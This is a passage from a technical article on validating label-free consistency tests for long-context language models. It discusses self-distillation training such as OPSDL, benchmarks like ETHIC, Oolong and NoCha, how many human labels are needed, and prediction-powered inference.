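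Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *OPSDL*, published in April 2026, compare the two conditions one token at a time. As in LongPO, the model writes a question about a chunk of a long document. It then answers the question with the whole document in its context window. For each token of that answer, the researchers calculate how likely the same model would have been to write it after reading only the chunk. The training signal for token yₜ is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

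Aₜ = log [p(yₜ | chunk, question, earlier tokens) / p(yₜ | whole document, question, earlier tokens)]

Training makes the token more likely when the model reads the whole document if Aₜ is positive, and less likely if Aₜ is negative. If Aₜ is near zero, training barely changes the token's probability.

In the six-chapter story, for example, the model might be about to name Victor's final location. The signal can be calculated without knowing the correct answer. If "ship" has a probability of 0.6 given chapter 5 but 0.2 given the whole story, writing "ship" produces a signal of log 3, or about 1.1, and training makes that word more likely. If "harbour" has probabilities of 0.1 and 0.5, the signal is about −1.6.

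The table shows Qwen2.5-7B's scores on RULER before and after this training.

| Input length in tokens | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 94.9 | 94.3 |
| 8,000 | 92.9 | 92.3 |
| 16,000 | 92.0 | 90.0 |
| 32,000 | 89.2 | 87.1 |
| 64,000 | 68.8 | 80.4 |
| 128,000 | 25.1 | 73.8 |

The score at 128,000 tokens almost tripled, while every score up to 32,000 fell slightly. The MMLU score also fell, from 74.3 to 73.1. The 14-billion-parameter version had smaller drops on short inputs, and the 32-billion-parameter version had none on RULER. Zhang and colleagues also tried LongPO on their own data. It raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score at 128,000 tokens to 61.3 but failed to converge on the two larger models.

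### Better reading or trained-in agreement?

These results support the assumption that short-context answers are usually better. If they weren't, training a model towards them shouldn't raise its scores on tests with gold labels. The gains also extend beyond synthetic tests. OPSDL raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 26.2 to 32.6 on LongBench v2, which has multiple-choice questions about realistic documents.

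The RULER scores also show that the gap between short and long inputs narrowed almost entirely because results on long inputs improved. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B scored 69.8 points lower at 128,000 tokens than at 4,000. Afterwards the difference was 20.5 points. Better results on long inputs account for 48.7 points of this 49.3-point reduction, and worse results on short inputs account for the other 0.6.

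But the untrained models were easy to improve. According to Sun and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B was originally trained on inputs of up to 32,000 tokens, but its score of 25.1 comes from texts four times that length. Mistral-7B also had a 32,000-token window. Such models unsurprisingly answer better from a chunk, and the results are much weaker evidence about a current model that already handles 128,000 tokens well.

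The questions are also easier to split than most questions about a novel. In LongPO and OPSDL, the model writes each question from one chunk, so that chunk should be enough to answer it. This trains the model to find the right passage and ignore the rest, not to combine 27 chapters. Chen and colleagues also left RULER's counting tasks out of their evaluation because current models struggle with counting itself. SoLoPO uses questions that draw on several documents, but it puts all the relevant ones in the short version.

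After training of this kind, a high agreement score is weaker evidence that a model understands long texts, because the model may have learned to reproduce its short-context answers, including the wrong ones. *Soft-NBCE* (2026) trains in the opposite direction, moving the model's chunk-by-chunk output closer to its output for the whole document. This should also raise agreement, although the two approaches start from opposite assumptions about which answer is better.

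A model can also become more consistent by getting worse on chunks. The SoLoPO penalty shrinks if the preferred answer becomes more likely given the long version or less likely given the short one. The other half of the training guards against the latter by rewarding good answers to the short version. LongPO's safeguard is that the original model it uses for comparison stays fixed within each round of training.

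OPSDL seems to have less protection. Zhang and colleagues say that the short-context "teacher" shares the weights of the model in training and changes along with it, although their algorithm lists it as a separate model. Training can fail badly when the teacher changes. Gkountouras and colleagues trained a model to match the predictions it made when shown a solution that reached its most common answer. Accuracy rose when the teacher was a frozen copy, but training collapsed within a few steps when teacher and student shared live weights. The error being minimised fell to zero, which indicated a perfect match, even though the model's outputs had lost all variety.

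A teacher that follows its student's changes can amplify a habit far beyond its original level, which can be less obvious than a collapse. *Disentangling Self-Distillation* (2026) tracked how often a Qwen model wrote its calculations in base 9 after learning from a teacher that had seen a full reference response. The teacher initially did so 18% of the time. The trained model did so 7% of the time with a frozen teacher, 89% with a teacher that slowly followed the student's changes, and 100% with faster updates. This amplification didn't occur on the same task when the teacher had seen only the final answer. The same could presumably happen to a mistake about a text.

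OPSDL's results on labelled tests show no sign of such a failure. But the agreement between teacher and student could not have revealed one.

### Newer methods

Some later methods keep the short-context answers fixed. In *TransMem* (2026), the teacher sees only the evidence for an answer and the student sees the full context. Both use the same frozen model. Training changes only a memory component added for the student, so the original model's answers from short evidence can't get worse.

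In *Make Position Uninformative* (November 2026), Ma, Wang and colleagues apply the idea to a model's tendency to overlook documents in the middle of its input. They put the document with the answer in a random position among 20, shuffle the others, and train the model to give the same answer as a frozen copy that reads only the document with the answer. On 735 test questions, Vicuna-7B's accuracy rose from 52.0% to 60.7% on average and from 46.7% to 55.1% at the worst position. The training also lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score on a broader set of long-context tasks by 1.5 points.

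Their most useful finding for testers is that an imperfect reference can be good enough to improve a model even if it is too unreliable to grade one. The researchers normally drop training examples where the frozen copy answers incorrectly. When they kept these examples, about a quarter of Vicuna-7B's targets were wrong, yet its accuracy on questions about documents hardly changed. Qwen2.5-7B did up to 2.7 points worse than with the filter but still beat the untrained model. Both models seem to have learned mainly where to look in the text for the answer.

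In *SPELL* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2025), one model writes a question and a reference answer from a few documents, answers the question several times from a larger set, and judges whether each answer matches the reference. Its reward for writing a question is highest when it judges about half of its answers correct, and zero when every answer matches. A model that always repeats itself, as model B does, would therefore earn nothing for the questions it writes. On six labelled benchmarks, with inputs of up to 16,000 tokens, the method raised the average scores of three Qwen2.5 base models by 9 to 14 points.

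A tester who has the model from before and after such training can use the earlier version's chunk answers as a fixed reference for both versions. The tester can then see whether the whole-text answers moved towards that reference or the chunk answers moved away from it. If the chunk answers changed by more than the earlier version's answers vary between runs, the tester can label a few of the chunks whose answers changed to find out whether those answers got better or worse. With a closed model, the tester usually has no earlier version to compare and may not know how the developer trained it, so a high agreement score needs to be reported with a measurement of short-context accuracy.

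## Checking the method against a small set of human labels

A modest number of human answers can help a tester decide whether to trust a consistency test built without labels. With them, the tester can check whether the model's answers on individual chunks are right, whether the combining rule gives the right answer for the whole text, and whether higher agreement goes with higher accuracy. Each of these checks costs more than the one before it.

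| Question | What a person has to read | Rough number of labels |
|---|---|---|
| Are the chunk answers right? | Single chunks from many books | 100 |
| Does the combining rule work? | Complete texts, which can be short | All chunks of about 20 texts |
| Does agreement track accuracy? | Complete long texts | Several hundred |

Chunk labels are cheap because nobody has to finish a book, but they say nothing about the other two questions.

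The tester can also check the rule without novels, by repeating the screening check on real short stories instead of an invented one. A reader labels each part of a 5,000-word story and then the whole story, which takes about half an hour, and the tester applies the rule to those labels. If the rule works for all 20 stories, the 95% interval for its success rate runs from 84% to 100%. Novels probably have more flashbacks and late-revealed names than short stories, so a failure on short stories is more informative than a pass. For rules that merge lists of characters, *BOOKCOREF* (Martinelli, Bonomo and colleagues, 2025) provides whole books marked up to show which names and pronouns refer to the same person, although software did most of the marking.

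### What people found in ETHIC's chunk labels

Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2024) used chunk labels to build an answer key for long documents in *ETHIC*. One task is to list every item of a certain kind: characters in novels, people named in British parliamentary debates, numbers of patients in medical abstracts, or numbers in legal citations. GPT-4o labelled chunks of up to 1,024 tokens, and the researchers merged its lists and removed duplicates. They then checked 100 chunks from each domain by hand.

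The table gives F1 scores, which fall when a list omits correct items or includes wrong ones. The last two columns compare answers for whole documents with the merged GPT-4o labels.

| Domain | GPT-4o chunk labels against human labels | GPT-4o, whole text | Gemini 1.5 Pro, whole text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 96.5 | 54.4 | 61.8 |
| Debates | 99.0 | 69.6 | 75.4 |
| Medicine | 96.8 | 44.4 | 79.2 |
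| Law | 95.2 | 11.7 | 39.5 |

GPT-4o produced both the chunk labels and the whole-text answers from the same instructions, so its whole-text scores measure how consistent it is with itself. Its score of 54.4 on books could have been due to poor chunk labels, but the human check suggests that most of the disagreement comes from failures on the whole text. Gemini beat GPT-4o in every domain when scored against GPT-4o's own labels, so a bias towards the reference model can't explain that ranking.

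The wording of the question also helps the combining rule work, because models have to list each part of a name as a separate word. The merged list needs to include "Tom" and "Sawyer" but doesn't have to show that they are one person.

Lee and colleagues checked only the individual chunks, not the merged lists. Merging keeps every invented name, but it can recover a name missed in one chunk from another. The F1 score of 96.5 combines both kinds of error, so a tester repeating this check should count invented and missed names separately.

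The low whole-text scores also mix reading failures with writing failures. About 91% of the word sequences in GPT-4o's answers to this task were repeats, which suggests that it often got stuck listing the same items.

The researchers first had GPT-4o review its own chunk labels, but it often rejected correct ones. A second pass by the same model is therefore a poor substitute for human review.

### How many chunks to check

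Suppose a person checks 100 chunk answers and finds 90 right. The Wilson interval for the true accuracy p, given an observed share p̂ in a sample of n, is

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p̂ = 0.9 and n = 100, it runs from about 83% to 94%. *GraphNIAH* (2026), a test of long-context reasoning over networks, prints intervals of this kind next to its accuracy scores. The table shows what more checking would buy if 90% of the answers were right each time.

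| Chunks checked | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 50 | 79% to 96% |
| 100 | 83% to 94% |
| 200 | 85% to 93% |
| 400 | 87% to 93% |
| 1,000 | 88% to 92% |

A hundred human labels is a reasonable number for most purposes. That is enough to distinguish a reference that is 90% accurate from one that is 75% accurate, and halving the width of the confidence interval would take about four times as many labels.

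As with questions, chunks from the same novel aren't independent. If the correlation within a novel is 0.1, 25 chunks from each of four novels give about as much information as 29 independent chunks, while four from each of 25 novels give about as much as 77. Spreading the chunks across more novels adds no reading, since the reader sees only the chunk.

*CSWBench* (2026) shows how much an interval can widen when many of the checked statements come from the same stories. Two people independently checked 8,209 statements that a model had extracted from 36 stories, and a third settled their disagreements. They judged 98.40% of the statements accurate, with a reported interval of 97.86% to 98.89% from resampling whole stories. Treating every statement as independent would have given roughly 98.1% to 98.7%, an interval about half as wide, so the 8,209 statements gave only as much precision as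 about 2,300 independent ones.

People should label the chunks before they see the model's answers, because a plausible answer is easy to accept. They can also check the scoring without seeing the program's verdicts. In *CAPITU* (2026), a benchmark for following instructions in Brazilian Portuguese, a person judged 100 cases this way and agreed with the software on 92. In the other eight, the software had failed an answer that the person passed. *CAPITU* concludes that its accuracy scores are lower bounds, which is slightly too strong because even zero wrongly passed answers in 92 cases would be compatible with a true rate of up to 4%. A similar pattern of errors in a consistency test would mean that the scoring program understates agreement.

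### Answers computed from labelled items

Oolong includes lists of short texts, such as text messages, reviews and headlines, for models to classify and count. Bertsch and colleagues took these texts from datasets that already have labels. They leave the labels out of the input and use them to compute the right answer to each question. The reference therefore doesn't depend on the model being tested, and there is no need to trust model-made chunk answers.

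The one exception is that the researchers removed items that both GPT-4.1 nano and Llama 4 Maverick misclassified, because many of those items had the wrong label. They removed at most 0.635% of any dataset.

The table gives scores out of 100 by input length, from an updated version of the study. Numerical answers earn partial credit, which shrinks by a quarter for each unit of error.

| Model | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
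|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.9 | 87.6 | 81.9 | 70.6 | 62.4 |
| GPT-5 | 85.6 | 84.5 | 76.1 | 61.2 | 46.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.4 | 62.8 | 55.7 | 50.0 | 48.0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 71.0 | 54.5 | 47.8 | 41.0 | 39.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.1 | 69.8 | 56.8 | 36.6 | 25.1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 13.9 | 13.7 | 12.9 | 13.2 | 11.9 |

These models date from 2025 and are well behind the current frontier, but their results support the idea behind consistency testing. Most of them answered much better from shorter inputs on a task with a valid combining rule and gold labels.

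DeepSeek R1's score barely changed, but it was below the random baseline throughout. In a sample of its outputs, 56.3% contained no answer, often because the model had run out of tokens while reasoning. Stronger models also left questions unanswered. At 256,000 tokens, GPT-5.2 attempted only 32% of the questions, compared with 83% for GPT-5.

To find out which step was hard, Bertsch and colleagues gave four models the correct label next to every item, so the models only had to select and count. Scores rose by just 0.8 to 10.9 points. The models could mostly classify the items but couldn't keep track of so many.

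A tester could use these lists to calibrate a consistency test without hiring annotators. If the tester cuts a list into chunks, the correct count is known for each chunk and for the whole list, and the chunk counts add up exactly to the total. The tester can then measure chunk accuracy, whole-text accuracy and the agreement between chunk and whole-text answers for the same model on the same questions. Good results would support the choice of prompts and scoring, and the assumption that models answer more accurately on short texts. They wouldn't show that the test works for novels, where a character can have two names.

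The half of Oolong based on Dungeons & Dragons transcripts is closer to a novel. Fans of the show *Critical Role* had counted the dice rolls and spells in each episode, so a question about three episodes has a human label for each episode as well as for all three together. Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 64.7 on single episodes, which average 55,000 tokens, to 54.1 on three, and GPT-5's fell from 58.7 to 36.5. Memory of the show seems to contribute little to these scores, because when the researchers gave three models the episode numbers without the transcripts, the best run got 6 of 100 questions right. An episode is too long to serve as a chunk, though, so someone would have to divide the fans' counts further.

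### Comparing a label-free score with an outside ranking

Another way to validate a score made without labels is to check whether it ranks models in the same order as an established test. Hong, Yu and You tried this for translation in *ConsistencyChecker* (2025). A separate model writes ten English paragraphs, and the model being tested translates each one into a second language and back three times in a row. The score is the similarity between the last English version and the original, averaged over different sequences of languages.

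Hong and colleagues compared these scores with results from WMT 2024, an annual machine translation competition, and found a correlation above 0.7 on four of five language pairs. This is encouraging for a method that uses no reference translations, but it leaves many questions unanswered.

The comparison covered only six models, so a correlation of 0.7 has a 95% interval of about −0.26 to 0.96. One very weak model can also make the correlation much higher. On Czech to Ukrainian, Phi-3 Medium scored 44.9, while the other five scored between 95.9 and 98.1. Recalculating from the published scores gives a correlation of 0.998 with CometKiwi, one of the WMT measures, but only 0.68 without Phi-3 Medium. The correlation for English to Chinese falls less, from 0.92 to 0.86.

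The WMT figures came from CometKiwi and a ranking that averages CometKiwi with a second automatic measure, so they weren't human judgements either. Two automatic measures can miss the same errors, and the study lists the lack of human evaluation among its limitations.

The scores also depended on which paragraphs were used. Llama 3.1 70B scored 71.9 on paragraphs written by one Qwen model and 30.8 on those written by a smaller Qwen model, which moved it from slightly above Llama 3.1 8B to far below it.

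Even a perfect correlation would show only that the score ranks models correctly. It wouldn't show how accurate any of them is, or whether a drop in one model's score means a drop in its accuracy. A model that returned every paragraph untranslated would get a perfect consistency score. For long texts, comparing one model across questions or lengths is more useful.

### A matching test for novels

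Nobody seems to have checked whether agreement between chapter answers and whole-book answers correlates with accuracy on novels. The true and false claims that Karpinska and colleagues collected for the NoCha benchmark would be good data for this check.

The two claims in each pair differ in a single detail. In one pair about *The Tainted Cup*, one claim is that a character cannot work out which portal a key opens, and the other is that she can. The model reads the book with one claim at a time and gets credit only if it labels both correctly, so guessing scores 25%. A model that labels every claim true would answer with perfect consistency but get no pairs right.

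In 2024, Karpinska and colleagues found that GPT-4o led with 55.8%, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 49.4% and Gemini 1.5 Pro with 48.1%. No model with downloadable weights beat chance. Pham, Chang and Iyyer (2025) reported in *CLIPPER* that o1-preview led with 67.4% by February 2025. If errors on the two claims in a pair were independent, 67.4% would correspond to about 82% accuracy on single claims. Human readers agreed with 97.4% of the single labels. O1-preview is now more than two years old, so current models have probably closed much of the gap.

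The matching test would go as follows:

1. Ask the model about each claim with the whole book, as NoCha does.
2. Show the model each chapter separately with the same claim, and ask whether the chapter supports it, contradicts it or does neither.
3. Combine the chapter answers. The simplest rule calls a claim true if at least one chapter supports it and none contradicts it.
4. Using the human labels, compare the accuracy of the whole-book answers where they match the combined answer with their accuracy where they don't.
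5. Repeat this for shorter and longer books, and see whether agreement and accuracy fall together.

Agreement between the two answers would be a useful sign of accuracy if the whole-book answers were right on 85% of the claims where the two match and 35% of those where they differ, but it would be useless if the whole-book answers were right about 60% of the time in both groups.

The same labels can also show whether the short-context answers are more accurate. Every claim is either true or false, so exactly one answer is right whenever the two differ. Suppose they differ on 28 of 100 claims, and the chapter-based answer is right on 20 of those. McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.036, which is the probability that 28 fair coin flips would split at least that unevenly. *GraphNIAH* uses this test to compare different amounts of reasoning on the same 100 examples.

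The test could well fail for the chapter-based answers, since GPT-4o did worse on NoCha when it had less text. It scored 58.2% with the whole book, but 51.0% on nearly the same claims when Karpinska and colleagues gave it only the 50 excerpts that search software ranked most relevant to each claim. The software may have missed some of the evidence, so this isn't a direct test of reading by chapter.

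The combining rule is another problem. People judged how much of the book was needed to check 121 of the pairs. One or two sentences were enough for 12.4%, and a longer continuous passage was enough for 39.7%. The other 47.9% needed reasoning across the book, so a single chapter may not settle them. The rule is sound only for the first two groups, or about 63 pairs. Those pairs are also easier. The models averaged 59.8% on sentence-level pairs and 41.6% on pairs that needed the whole book. A tester should report the two kinds separately, because good results on the easier claims might not extend to the harder ones.

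With all 67 books, the tester could also calculate agreement and accuracy for each book. A correlation of 0.7 between agreement and accuracy would have a confidence interval of about 0.55 to 0.80, much narrower than with six models. But the average book has only 15 pairs, so its accuracy score has a standard error of about 13 points. That noise would make the correlation look weaker than it is.

The main practical obstacle is getting access to the claims. The NoCha team releases only a small sample, about classic books, to keep the rest out of training data. The team offers to run models on request, and it added 164 pairs from 13 more books in November 2024, according to NoCha's *A Novel Challenge for long-context language models*. An outsider would need the team's help to ask about single chapters.

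The public alternatives have weaker labels or older books. *NovelHopQA* (2025) covers 83 public-domain novels and tests models on both the short source passages and contexts of 64,000 to 128,000 tokens, so it reports accuracy on the same questions in short and long contexts. *SagaScale* (2026) uses full-length novels and also tests models without the book, which helps to measure memorisation.

Models can score very differently on model-written claims than on human-written ones. Pham and colleagues used a model to generate 19,000 claims from chapter outlines, at about $0.05 each, and found no errors in 83.3% of the 66 they checked by hand. After training on these claims, Llama 3.1 8B reached 76.0% on new claims of the same kind but only 32.2% on NoCha, whose claims were written by human readers. Pham and colleagues suggest that human readers ask about details that the outlines leave out. Claims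 built from chapter outlines could therefore make a chapter-based reference look better than it is.

### Prediction-powered inference

A tester can use a few whole-text human labels both to pass or fail the method and, combined with many labels from a model, to estimate an average. The second use is called prediction-powered inference. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) proved in *Prediction-Powered Inference* that it gives valid confidence intervals without any assumptions about how good the model's labels are.

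For a consistency test, let Z be 1 if a person finds the long-context answer right and 0 if not. Let G be 1 if that answer matches the chunk-based reference and 0 if it doesn't. The tester knows G for every question but Z for only a few. In its simplest form, the estimate of accuracy is

average of G on the unlabelled questions + average of (Z − G) on the labelled questions

The first part treats agreement as accuracy. The second part measures the resulting error on the questions that people have checked, and corrects for it.

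For example, suppose that the two answers match on 70% of 2,000 unlabelled questions. People label another 100, with these results:

| | Long-context answer right | Long-context answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the reference | 62 | 10 |
| Differs from the reference | 4 | 24 |

On the labelled questions, agreement is 72% and accuracy is 66%, so agreement overestimates accuracy by six points. Subtracting those six points from 70% gives an estimate of 64%. This correction accounts for the ten shared mistakes.

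The estimate can be improved by giving G a weight, λ:

λ × (average of G on unlabelled questions) + average of (Z − λG) on labelled questions

A weight of 0 ignores agreement and uses only the human labels, and a weight of 1 gives the simple version. *PPI++* (2023) introduced this weight because the original method can give wider intervals than the human labels alone when the model's labels are poor. With L labelled and U unlabelled questions, the best weight is

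λ = Cov(Z, G) / [(1 + L/U) Var(G)]

which is 0.68 in this example.

| Method | Estimated accuracy | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement alone | 70% | ±2.0, but around the wrong quantity |
| 100 human labels alone | 66% | ±9.3 |
| Combined, λ = 1 | 64% | ±7.5 |
| Combined, λ = 0.68 | 65% | ±6.9 |

A tester using only human labels would need about 179 of them to get a margin of 6.9 points, so using the agreement scores as well saves 79 labels.

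*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) applies the method to comparisons between translation systems and tests it on six WMT datasets. The paper also cites six earlier studies that use similar methods to estimate the quality of a single model, which is closer to what a tester needs here. When there are far more unlabelled examples than labelled ones, the share of human labels saved is roughly the square of the correlation between the human and automatic scores. A correlation of 0.3 saves 9% of the labels, while 0.7 saves 49%. A tester could therefore also use the matching test to work out how much money agreement scores can save.

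The guarantee holds only if the tester labels a random sample of all the questions. Labelling only questions about books that people have already read would take less work, but a correction based on famous novels may be wrong for obscure ones.
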